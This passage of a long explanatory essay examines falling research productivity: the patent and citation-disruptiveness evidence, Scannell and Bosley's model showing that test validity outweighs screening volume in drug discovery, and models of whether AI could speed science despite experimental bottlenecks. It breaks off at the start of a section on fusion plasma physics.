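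If firms were still finding ideas, growth should have sped up as research spending tripled. Fort and colleagues found that the link between a firm's patents and its growth had not weakened, but the part of growth that firms' own patents do not account for declined after the early 1990s. They suspect, but have not tested, that firms have become better at stopping rivals from using their ideas, so each idea now helps fewer companies.

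This settles the matter only if patents are a good measure of ideas. Firms keep many inventions secret instead of patenting them, and the habits of firms and patent offices change over forty years. Fort and colleagues therefore estimated separately how patenting changed across all firms at a given level of research spending. They found a clear decline in this common trend in only two of 18 tests, but one of the two was the most obvious test, which compared patents granted with R&D spending. Such a decline could mean that ideas were harder to find, or only that patent law had changed. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system could be more important for growth and harder to find.

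Patents are also a weak measure of research results in fields where testing is the bottleneck. A drug company can patent a compound years before a trial shows that it doesn't help patients, because a patent is evidence that an idea is new but not that it works. Patents per dollar can therefore rise in a field where ideas are plentiful but testing them is slow, as may be the case in drug research.

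*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) measures the results of R&D in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 by the productivity of the firms that paid for it, rather than by patents. In the early years, 10 percent more R&D was associated with about 0.1 percent higher productivity the following year. By 2008–2018, that figure had nearly doubled. Under the common assumption that knowledge loses 15 percent of its value a year, the return on an extra dollar of R&D rose from 8.8 to 23.5 percent.

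Ando and colleagues attribute the economy's weak growth to obsolescence. When one firm's research makes another firm's product worthless, part of the first firm's gain is the other's loss. For example, VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. One of them, Lotus, replaced it as market leader after 1983. More effective research could therefore raise firms' returns while adding little to overall growth. The evidence for rising obsolescence is less direct than the evidence for rising returns, because Ando and colleagues infer it mainly by ruling out other explanations and from how firms respond to their rivals' spending.

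Ando and colleagues also ask why managers had not noticed and cut their budgets if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. The question is fair, but drug companies kept raising their budgets for decades through a similar decline.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones's explanation, known as the burden of knowledge, is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Newton could master most of the physics of his time, but a new physicist today has three more centuries of it to learn. Researchers can study for longer or specialise. Those who specialise need colleagues who know the other parts of the subject, so teams grow.

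The rising age of first-time inventors and the growth of teams fit this explanation, but other things could produce the same trends. Universities may keep people in training because there are too few permanent jobs, and teams may grow because equipment has become more expensive. Fort and colleagues add that Jones did not connect inventors' ages or team sizes to economic output in the data. Later starts alone could not explain much of the decline. If researchers work until 65, starting at 30 instead of 25 shortens a career by an eighth, which is small next to a 41-fold fall. Most of the effect would have to come from specialisation and the difficulty of coordinating large teams.

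If the burden of knowledge is the main problem, ability should matter more than it does in fields where progress is limited by the speed of experiments. Someone who learned twice as fast could reach the frontier sooner, or cover two specialities and need fewer colleagues. Jones's data do not show whether this is true, because they include when people started and whom they worked with, but not how quickly they learned.

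### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Researchers also look for a slowdown by studying how later work cites each paper. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Their index is based on the idea that when a paper changes its field, later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on, but when it only adds to that work, they cite both.

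A paper's score on the index is an average over the later papers that cite it, its references, or both. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the original paper but none of the original's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. Scores therefore range from −1 to 1. For example, if six later papers cite only the original paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4.

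Park and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Since the total number of papers had grown enormously, this would mean that many more scientists were producing about as many highly disruptive papers as before, much as drug companies produced about as many drugs.

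Critics think that much of the fall comes from poor records. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, no later paper can appear to cite those references, so the paper gets a perfect score of 1 if anyone cites it. Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that such gaps are more common among older papers. If 40 percent of papers from 1945 lacked references in the database and all the others scored zero, the average for 1945 would be 0.4. If only 2 percent of papers from 2010 had the same gap, the average would drop to 0.02, a fall of 95 percent with no change in how science works.

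Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a separate problem they call citation inflation. Reference lists have become longer, and an author who cites sixty papers is more likely than one who cites fifteen to cite both a given paper and something that paper was based on. This lowers the paper's score even if it was just as original.

Park and colleagues had already adjusted some of their results for changes in citation habits. They replied to Holst and colleagues that a statistically significant decline remains after removing papers without references. That answers the claim that there was no decline, but it doesn't show that the decline is large. With millions of papers, even a trivial decline will be statistically significant, and the original finding attracted attention because the fall was so large.

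Most of the other measures of scientific progress that Clancy reviews also point to a slowdown. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in science went to discoveries published in the previous twenty years, but the share is now closer to half. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of prizewinning discoveries and found no clear preference for those made after the 1940s, although far more people now do research. Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in equal samples of paper titles and found that the variety of ideas grew for most of the period from 1900 to 2005 but has shrunk since. Each measure has flaws. For example, a longer wait for a Nobel Prize may only mean that more discoveries are waiting for the same number of prizes.

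### What the trends can show about causes

Together, these studies make it hard to believe that constant research effort will sustain constant percentage growth. They provide much less evidence about the reason, because anything that comes between effort and results can lower research productivity. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be doing more research to defend their market position. Clancy lists companies' retreat from basic science, the ageing of scientists and the pressure to collect citations.

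The cause matters for anyone who hopes to speed up growth by adding researchers, human or artificial. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reasons that, if Bloom and colleagues are right, the answer is simply more researchers, and perhaps better ones, whereas Fort and colleagues' findings suggest that the obstacle may lie elsewhere. Even in the model that Bloom and colleagues favour, permanently doubling the number of researchers speeds up growth only for a while. They estimate that the economy would end up about 23 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been, and chips about 32 times as dense. The average for the economy is therefore a poor guide to what more researchers would achieve in any one field.

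Looking at where the slowdown occurred can help identify its causes. Lashkari and Pearce (2026) reason that if ideas are getting harder to find, most firms and industries should slow down, perhaps in proportion to how much research they do. The slowdown should be concentrated if it comes from the behaviour of a few dominant companies. They find that it is broad in US manufacturing, and that R&D there raises productivity less than it used to. Ando and colleagues studied the same sector and found the opposite trend in the effect of R&D. Even a broad slowdown would not show that ideas are getting harder to find, because a change in patent law, taxes or the training of scientists could also affect every industry at once.

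## A model in which better tests outweigh more tests

Scannell and Bosley used a model to work out how much drug research would gain from better tests rather than more of them, which trends in research productivity do not show. In the model, researchers search a huge set of candidates for the few that would help patients. Scannell and Bosley had drug molecules in mind but think the model applies to many searches in which good candidates are rare and a series of measurements narrows the possibilities.

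### How the model works

Each candidate has a score, Y, on a test such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein or how far it shrinks a tumour in a mouse. It also has a value, R, for how well it would do in people. Researchers can measure Y for every candidate they test, but they learn R only for the few that reach human trials. In the main version of the model, Y and R each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are also jointly normal, so a candidate's expected R rises in a straight line with Y, even for the most extreme scores.

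The correlation between Y and R, written ρ, is the test's predictive validity. A test ranks the candidates perfectly if ρ is 1 and does no better than random selection if ρ is 0.

Researchers select every candidate whose score reaches a threshold. A candidate counts as good if its R reaches a separate threshold, which rises when regulators become stricter or existing drugs improve. The positive predictive value is the share of selected candidates that are good. If researchers select 200 candidates and 10 are good, the positive predictive value is 5 percent.

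In this model, faster testing is equivalent to stricter selection. A laboratory that accepts only the top 1% of candidates has to test about 100 for each one it accepts, and one that accepts only the top 0.1% has to test about 1,000. Cheap, fast screening is useful because it lets researchers accept a smaller fraction of candidates.

Drug candidates normally go through several stages of testing. Each stage has a true positive rate, which is the share of good candidates that pass, and a false positive rate, which is the share of bad candidates that pass. Each stage multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate.

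Suppose a company starts with one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, and each of three stages passes 50 percent of the good candidates and 5 percent of the bad. The ratio improves tenfold at each stage, so the company ends with one good candidate for every bad one. If each stage instead passes 10 percent of the bad candidates, the ratio improves only fivefold per stage, and the company ends with eight bad candidates for every good one. A stage that passes good and bad candidates at the same rate doesn't improve the ratio, however many it rejects.

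### Why a small change in correlation matters

A simple illustration shows how testing more candidates compares with testing them better. Suppose researchers test N candidates and pick the one with the highest score. Its expected true value is

ρ × E[max of N]

where E[max of N] is the highest score they can expect among N candidates. This is about 3.24 standard deviations above average for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.

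| Candidates tested | ρ | Expected true value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 |

Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 helps more than testing ten times as many candidates. With the poorer test, the researchers would need to test about 23,000 candidates to reach 1.62. Extreme scores are rare, so the best score rises very slowly as the number of candidates grows.

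Improving the test does not always help more than testing more candidates. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates raises the expected value by 19 percent whatever the correlation ρ is, but increasing ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by only 12.5 percent. In this illustration, adding 0.1 to ρ helps more than that tenfold increase in candidates only if ρ starts below about 0.53.

Scannell and Bosley instead measured success by the positive predictive value, and considered cases where one candidate in 100 was good and cases where one in 100,000 was. For much of the range they examined, changing ρ by 0.1 had a larger effect than changing the number of candidates tested tenfold. When ρ was very low, even a thousandfold increase or more in the number of candidates made little difference. Testing more candidates helped most when ρ was high and good candidates were very rare. They therefore advise improving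 a test before speeding it up.

*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and researchers accept only the top-scoring one in 10,000. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the positive predictive value from 5 to 10 percent, the same effect as testing about 40 times as many candidates. A good candidate must have a true value at least 3.1 standard deviations above average, but accepted candidates average only about 1.6 standard deviations above when ρ is 0.4 and 2.0 when it is 0.5. Only accepted candidates that are much better than the typical accepted one are therefore good, and a small rise in the accepted group's average makes them much more common.

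More stages do not easily make up for poor tests. In another of Scannell and Bosley's comparisons, a tenth of the candidates were good, and each test had a pass mark that a tenth of the original candidates would reach. A perfect test would require screening ten candidates per success. One test with a correlation of 0.9 required 14, two tests at 0.7 required 33, and three at 0.6 required 70. The single 0.9 test also left a higher share of good candidates among those selected. Adding stages raises that share, but each stage rejects some good candidates. Four tests at 0.3 required about 739 candidates per success, and just over half of those selected were still bad.

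An additional test can even make decisions worse if its results closely follow those of the first test but have little to do with patients' outcomes. So agreement between two animal tests is not good evidence that either predicts what will happen in people. Tests that go wrong for different reasons are more useful together. Scannell told Lubroth that this was the attraction of the compounds behind Etheros, a biotech company that Scannell co-founded. The compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded studies covering four species and very different kinds of injury. Each study may be a poor guide to human disease, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

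### What a better test is worth

Drug companies and investors usually value a drug in development by multiplying the expected reward by the chance of passing each remaining stage, then subtracting the expected costs. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, point out that this method cannot measure the value of good decisions, because the chance of passing a stage covers both good drugs passing and bad drugs passing by mistake.

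For example, two mid-stage trials may cost the same and have the same pass rate. One measures symptoms that often improve on a placebo, while the other measures a biological marker that helps cause the disease and does not respond to placebos. Passing the second trial is much better evidence that a drug works. The standard method would assign the two drugs the same value unless someone adjusted the later odds by hand, and it doesn't specify how large the adjustment should be.

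Mellnik and Scannell distinguish a trial's measured result, the result it would give without measurement error, and the drug's real capacity to succeed. In their four-stage example, the correlations between the error-free results and real capacity are 0.5, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.8. A candidate starts with about a 5 percent chance of being good enough to earn a worthwhile return. That chance rises to 6, 11, 24 and 38 percent as the candidate passes each stage. If all the correlations were zero, just as many candidates would pass, but the survivors' chance would still be 5 percent, so a company could not tell the two cases apart from its pass rates alone.

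They also found that improving a weak test can help far more than improving a strong one. In an example with a single trial, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 increased a successful candidate's chance of a worthwhile return by 18 percent, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased it by only 1.5 percent. The trial passed 39 percent of candidates, so even perfect selection could improve the chance by a factor of only 2.6, and a test with a correlation of 0.8 is already close to that limit.

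Scannell and colleagues estimated that raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 for all research before human trials would be worth nearly as much to a typical large company as doubling the profit on each new drug. The estimate depends on assumed costs and profits. Scannell owns a consultancy whose clients include firms that sell disease models, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

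### How good disease models retire themselves

If small differences in correlation matter this much, a modest decline in the quality of tests could have cancelled out large improvements in speed. Scannell and Bosley suggest how such a decline could have happened without any individual test getting worse. A good disease model, such as the animal models of bacterial infection mentioned earlier, falls out of use once the drugs found with it have become cheap generics. Poor models stay in use because they haven't led to a cure and researchers have nothing better.

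Laboratory models of stomach acid led to two classes of safe and effective drugs, and companies then had little use for the models. Cancer models have lasted much longer. The US National Cancer Institute began routinely screening compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells in 1955 and switched to 60 human cancer cell lines in 1985. According to Scannell and colleagues, these fast-growing cells resembled only a small group of cancers. Drugs found with them worked well against some of these cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with advanced cancer.

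This is a version of the harder-frontier explanation, although Scannell and Bosley criticize the usual argument about low-hanging fruit. People who make that argument often judge how high the fruit hangs by how much research it takes to reach it, which is circular. In Scannell and Bosley's account, researchers run out of good models for diseases that still lack good treatments.

Other researchers have confirmed that companies moved to harder diseases, which is part of this account. *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (2011), using records on more than 28,000 compounds, links the decline in productivity to a growing concentration of investment in areas with unmet medical needs and a high risk of failure. In *The endless frontier?* (2020), Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues found the same concentration in 50,150 projects, some earlier and some later, especially in cancer, where potential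 sales are high and success is rare. Neither paper establishes that poor models make those diseases hard.

### Evidence from the history of drugs

In the decades after the Second World War, doctors often tried new compounds directly on patients. They could test few this way, often understood little about how the compounds worked, and ran trials that would look careless today. But testing a compound on patients predicts its effects in patients very well. Chance observations by doctors also led to the main classes of antidepressants.

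Antibiotics allow a more direct comparison. In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes at most, partly on infected mice, and discovered Prontosil, the first useful sulfa drug. The dye that led to Prontosil had no effect on bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form, so a dish test alone would have missed it. Decades later, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens of up to 500,000 compounds each, mostly looking for molecules that acted on a single bacterial protein. It found five leads but no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Bacteria have barriers and pumps that keep many compounds out, and a screen on an isolated protein cannot detect whether a compound will get past them.

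In the model, the best of 200 compounds on a test with a correlation of 0.8 is more likely to work in people than the best of ten million on a test with a correlation of 0.2. Scannell and colleagues chose those correlations for illustration, and nobody measured them. The later companies also had a harder goal, drugs that would kill many kinds of bacteria, and their libraries contained too few suitable compounds. Still, companies had found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s with tests much like Domagk's.

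More recent successes in cancer also fit the argument. Imatinib, approved in 2001, treats a leukaemia that in its early phase has a single dominant genetic cause, so genetically uniform laboratory cells are a fair model of that phase. Imatinib stops working once the leukaemia evolves into a genetically varied cancer, which such cells do not resemble. By 2018, drugs aimed at cancer-causing genes had transformed the treatment of a few cancers, but only around 5 percent of American patients with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from them.

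Pammolli and colleagues found that failure rates fell after 2010 in most phases of development, though in human trials they remained above 1990s levels. Cancer projects improved significantly both before human trials and in their first phase. Drugs for the nervous system did worse than before in the last phase, and Pammolli and colleagues attribute the field's low productivity partly to animal models that predict poorly. We would expect this pattern if genetics had improved cancer models but done less for brain research. But a higher pass rate in early trials is only weak evidence of better decisions, since bad drugs can pass too.

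### Why companies and universities neglect better tests

A company can patent a new molecule before knowing whether it is useful, but a company that pays for a better model cannot stop its competitors from benefiting. For example, Gilead's profits on sofosbuvir, a drug that helped make hepatitis C curable, became a political controversy, but few politicians have heard of the laboratory system that made such drugs possible.

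Universities have little incentive to do this work, even though they don't need to make a profit. Scannell told Lubroth that researchers do not get papers into *Nature* by spending years checking whether a particular mouse responds to known drugs as people do. Selling the results would not bring in much money either. *Biopharmaceutical R&D outsourcing*, by Billette de Villemeur, Scannell and Versaevel, links research that benefits many firms and projects to large drug companies' ability to capture a disproportionate share of its value. Innogen's summary of that work, *The hidden cost of R&D outsourcing*, concludes that universities cannot realistically expect to capture much of the value of such research if they license it to drug or biotech firms.

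Managers can also measure speed much more easily than validity. A laboratory can report how many compounds it screened last month, but it may not know for ten years how good its test was. In one review of 28 documents prepared for doctors running first human trials, fewer than a third contained any attempt to justify the choice of animal model. Scannell and colleagues suggest that groups of companies working on the same disease pay jointly for better tests, so that no single firm bears the whole cost of tests its rivals will also use.

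### Weak points in the argument

The most serious difficulty is that researchers can rarely measure ρ. They would need to try a representative sample of drug candidates in people, including those that failed the test, which they have good reasons not to do. They would also need hundreds of candidates to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Nobody has therefore shown directly that the average validity of disease models declined after 1950. If the only evidence that a model is poor is that its drugs fail, blaming the failures on the model is as circular as the argument about low-hanging fruit.

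Some evidence avoids this circularity because researchers can collect it before the outcome is known. Drug projects are roughly twice as likely to succeed if human genetics links the target to the disease. Researchers can also compare a model with the patients it is supposed to represent and spot problems before a trial fails. In 19 animal studies of the stroke drug tirilazad, the typical delay before treatment was ten minutes, but in the failed human trials it was five hours.

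The assumption of joint normality also matters. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and got results that were often, but not always, similar. A correlation is an average over all candidates, so it can be low even when a test picks out the few good ones perfectly. Suppose one compound in 100,000 works and scores ten standard deviations above the rest. The correlation between score and success is then only about 0.03, yet a large enough screen would find the compound easily. In such a field, testing more candidates would be the right strategy. But if the highest-scoring compounds tend to share a flaw that the test does not measure, screening more compounds will help even less than the model predicts.

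The model also leaves out how much money and time a better test takes to develop. An extra 0.1 of correlation may be worth 40 times as many candidates, but a funder still needs to know which is cheaper. Hepatitis C shows how long a better test can take. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could not grow it reliably in cells. A decade later, after many false leads, a group created the replicon, a shortened version of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside laboratory cells. Companies then used it to develop the drugs that cure the disease. The inventors needed skill but also built on similar work with other viruses, so it is hard to say how much sooner abler scientists would have succeeded.

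Ability can also enter the model through judgement, because Scannell and colleagues count an experienced scientist's gut feeling as a kind of test. A researcher with better judgement has a higher ρ, so greater ability can help where adding researchers would not, as in the imaginary field described earlier. Judgement still depends on the information available. A careful reader could have discounted the tirilazad results by comparing the treatment times, but would not have learned from that comparison which stroke drug would work.

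## How to tell what is holding a field back

Funders who value better tests still have to decide how to divide their money between tests and researchers. The best split depends on how far good thinking can make up for scarce testing. A model with two inputs is enough to show why.

Let T stand for the amount of good thinking in a field and V for the amount of validation its researchers can do, and suppose that the field's rate of progress is

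output = 1 / (0.5/T + 0.5/V)

This is the harmonic mean of T and V, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. When both are 1, output is 1. Doubling T alone raises output by a third, and even unlimited T only doubles it, because researchers still have to wait for their tests.

Other assumptions give very different results. If careful reasoning could fully replace experiments, output would be the ordinary average of T and V. If every idea needed a fixed amount of testing, output would equal the smaller of the two.

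| Can thinking replace testing? | Output if T doubles | Output if T is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 1.5 | Unlimited |
| Partly (harmonic mean) | 1.33 | 2 |
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |

What holds a field back also depends on what it already has. If V is 0.1 and T is 1, doubling T raises their harmonic mean by about 5 percent, while doubling V raises it by 83 percent.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, is the same reasoning applied to time. If thinking takes 20 percent of a project's time and testing takes the rest, making the thinking instant still leaves 80 percent of the original time, so the project finishes only 1.25 times faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists some of the slow steps in biology: legal agreements between universities and permission to use protected genomic data take many months, and revising a paper for a journal can take years.

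### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Benjamin Jones, the economist behind the burden of knowledge, developed a fuller version of this model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which divides research into many tasks, some of which machines perform. An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how strongly weak inputs hold back strong ones in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the median field, inputs combined roughly as a harmonic mean. But the study compared teams made up of different people, so its estimate shows how colleagues' contributions combine, which may differ from how thinking combines with testing.

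Equipment, materials and other non-labour costs make up about a third of R&D spending. Jones calculates that progress would speed up 2.25-fold if machines became infinitely good at all the tasks behind that third, and 1.44-fold if they became infinitely good at only half of them. Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. If infinitely capable AI took over all the machine tasks and a quarter of the human tasks, progress could speed up fourfold. If it took over all the machine tasks and 90 percent of the human tasks, the limit would be 225-fold.

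These limits assume that laboratories can move money from tasks that have become cheap to tasks that have not. Laboratories can also do this in the two-input model. If a laboratory used to spend half its budget on thinking and can now spend that half on tests, V doubles and the limit on output rises from 2 to 4. This assumes the laboratory can buy more tests at the same price, which is unlikely if the tests need time on a particle accelerator.

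The effect of computers on economics suggests that bottlenecks are strong. Jones says that a computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. As Charles Jones, a different economist, writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

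### Able people can change the tests

The main reply to these models is that V is not fixed. Able researchers can choose more informative experiments, need fewer of them, or invent new kinds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI researchers could reuse data from old experiments but, like the models, predicts that extra researchers would eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for new experiments.

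If doubling T also makes each test 50 percent more informative, V is effectively 1.5, and output rises by 71 percent instead of 33 percent. In the project where testing takes 80 percent of the time, instant thinking that also halves the number of experiments makes the work 2.5 times as fast, instead of 1.25 times.

Better ideas can also be cheaper to test, since a drug with a larger effect needs a smaller trial.

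In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if neither input can replace the other, 0.5 if output follows the harmonic mean of the two, and above 1 if extra thinking can largely make up for scarce experiments.

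Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which implies substitution is easy. But when they counted experiments close in size to the largest current models, instead of raw computing power, the estimate was about zero. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the models grew so fast that each full-sized experiment became more expensive. They do not know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and assumed every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models.

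Most of the AI researchers Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the running time of experiments. They know the work well, but they can only guess what a far more capable researcher could do with the same experiments.

The best-known case for large gains comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a particular task and over what period. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and greater intelligence can likewise add little when other factors limit progress. Amodei lists five: the speed of the outside world, data, the unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists,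 for example, have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

Amodei argues that these limits hold intelligence back at first, but that it gradually gets around many of them. Researchers might learn from cells what they now have to learn from live animals, or build the larger accelerator sooner. Amodei thinks powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but is very sceptical that it could fit a century into one year, because some experiments have to follow one another. The essay acknowledges that these figures are guesses, and Amodei's company sells AI.

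Some readers think even this concedes too much. A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can be confident a bottleneck cannot be bypassed when AI may give it more thought than civilisation has ever given any topic.

Amodei and the economists disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jones also expects enormous gains if AI can do nearly all the tasks in a field, and Amodei assumes an AI that directs laboratories as well as analysing data. They differ mainly over how many tasks AI will still be unable to do. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, accepts that capable AI should make validation easier, since much of validation is reasoning. The remaining limits are things reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or an institution's authority to approve a risky decision.

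### Signs of a binding constraint

If a shortage of able people is holding a field back, progress should speed up when able people arrive and slow down when they leave. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how German science departments were affected by the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and by the Allied bombing of buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted. Losing star scientists did much more harm. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

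Modern laboratories may depend more on their equipment. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute, 2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions in which scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and lasting fall in output.

The output a field loses when researchers leave can also overstate what it would gain by adding more. If thinking cannot replace testing at all and a field has just enough of both, halving the amount of thinking halves output, but doubling it adds nothing. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online essay, describes an imaginary AI company with the usual computing power but fewer researchers and less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with a huge, fast automated workforce to make correspondingly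 more, but that follows only if the bottlenecks are weak.

If tests or data are the constraint, progress should speed up when they become cheaper. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* describes an unusually clear case of data becoming cheaper. In July 2021, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 program made predicted structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins freely available. Determining one in a laboratory could take years. If cheaper tests do not help, testing may still be the constraint, because the tests may be poor guides, as many drug screens seem to have been.

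A change in funding rules can reveal an institutional constraint if the same researchers then achieve more with the same equipment and budget. But funders who offer scientists more freedom often also give them more money and choose people who were already likely to succeed.

A growing backlog of untested ideas suggests that testing is too slow. DeBardeleben points to 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, after giving an AI model about 4,000 open problems. Computers had checked many of the proofs, but mathematicians still had to review the rest and absorb the results.

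In other fields, the backlog of untested ideas may not be worth testing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ideas did once researchers carried them out. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared 912 AI-written economics papers with human ones and attributed about 71 percent of the quality gap to the ideas and 29 percent to the execution. A field with thousands of untested ideas can therefore still be short of good ones. The lack of a backlog also does not show that a field can test all its ideas, because researchers tend not to write up proposals they know nobody can test.

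It also matters whether experts can recognise a correct answer. If they can, the difficulty lies in finding it, and more capable researchers could help a great deal. Otherwise, more proposals will only add to the confusion. But experts may reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes a simulation of competitive funding in which reviewers pushed research towards mediocrity unless they were unusually tolerant of proposals unlike their own. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is useful evidence only where an independent test, such as whether a device works, eventually shows whether they were right.

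When a few people produce most of a field's advances, ability may be scarce. Amodei notes that the same researchers often make several of biology's major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck or the number of experiments. But early success also brings money, good students and better equipment. Myers and Tham describe many studies showing that funders and institutions deny some scientists resources for reasons that probably have little to do with their productivity.

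Research output can become concentrated in a small group even without differences in ability. In the model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), all researchers are equally able, but only those who have caught up with the latest knowledge can add to it. The model suggests that the group at the front, which may write most of the papers before the next major innovation, is about the square root of the field's size, or about 100 people in a field of 10,000.

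Amodei's other evidence is that some discoveries came later than they could have. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The delay suggests missing insight only if the necessary experiments had already been done, but biologists first had to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria. Amodei also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, who worked for years without support. That example is at least as much evidence that institutions were the obstacle, since the able researcher was already there.

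### What growth in headcount shows about ability

Many fields have grown enormously without speeding up, but this is weak evidence that something other than talent held them back. In the two-input model, suppose a field's headcount grows tenfold while its testing capacity stays the same. If average ability halves, which is roughly what Ekerdt and Wu estimate for American researchers since 1960, total ability grows only fivefold.

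Some of those researchers will duplicate each other's work, a problem known as "stepping on toes" in growth models such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If doubling the effort yields 68 percent more ideas, as Bloom and colleagues assumed in one of their estimates, a fivefold increase in ability provides about 3.3 times as much useful thinking. Output then rises by only 54 percent. If each advance has also come to require 50 percent more work, progress will hardly speed up.

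Now suppose that headcount stays the same but the researchers become twice as able. If they think twice as well and also learn twice as much from each test, both inputs double and so does output, which is more than the tenfold increase in headcount achieved. If they think twice as well but learn no more from each test, output rises by a third, which is less than the headcount increase achieved. So the value of ability depends heavily on whether it makes testing more productive, which counts of researchers don't measure.

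Past growth may also be a poor guide to future growth. Ekerdt and Wu expect researchers' average ability to stop falling once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce. They estimate that selection among graduates offset a little of the fall, because research took a shrinking share of graduates as college attendance grew.

Growth in headcount is an especially weak test of what exceptionally able people could do. If ability follows a bell curve, the expected ability of the best person in a field rises only slowly as the field grows. Expanding a field from 1,000 people to 10,000, even with newcomers as able on average as the existing researchers, would raise it by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because many of the people best suited to the field will already have joined it. A large expansion can therefore add hardly anyone abler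 than the field's earlier leaders, in which case the field's record provides no direct evidence about whether such people would have made a difference.

Growth in headcount is better evidence about what is holding a field back when the newcomers have already shown that they are as able as the people they join. This is why economists have studied the sudden arrival of established mathematicians from abroad.

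## Fusion energy: physics, machines and money

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as happens in the sun. Physicists have been trying to build a fusion power plant since about 1950 and have not yet succeeded. Because they have measured their progress in the same units throughout, we can see when the field moved quickly and when it stopped, and ask whether it was short of money, machines or ideas at the time.

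### What a fusion plasma must do

Nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. At the temperatures this requires, the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more easily than any other fuel. Each reaction produces a neutron and a helium nucleus, called an alpha particle. The neutron escapes with four-fifths of the energy, and the alpha particle carries the remaining 3.5 million electronvolts. The alpha particle is charged, so a magnetic field can keep it in the plasma, where it heats the fuel.

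A plasma that stays hot through this heating alone has ignited. In 1955 John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out what useful fusion would require by comparing the energy a plasma gains with the energy it loses. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive the modern version. Suppose that each cubic metre of plasma contains n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The alpha particles then supply heat at a rate of

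¼ n²⟨σv⟩Eα

where Eα is the energy of one alpha particle and ⟨σv⟩, the reactivity, measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature.

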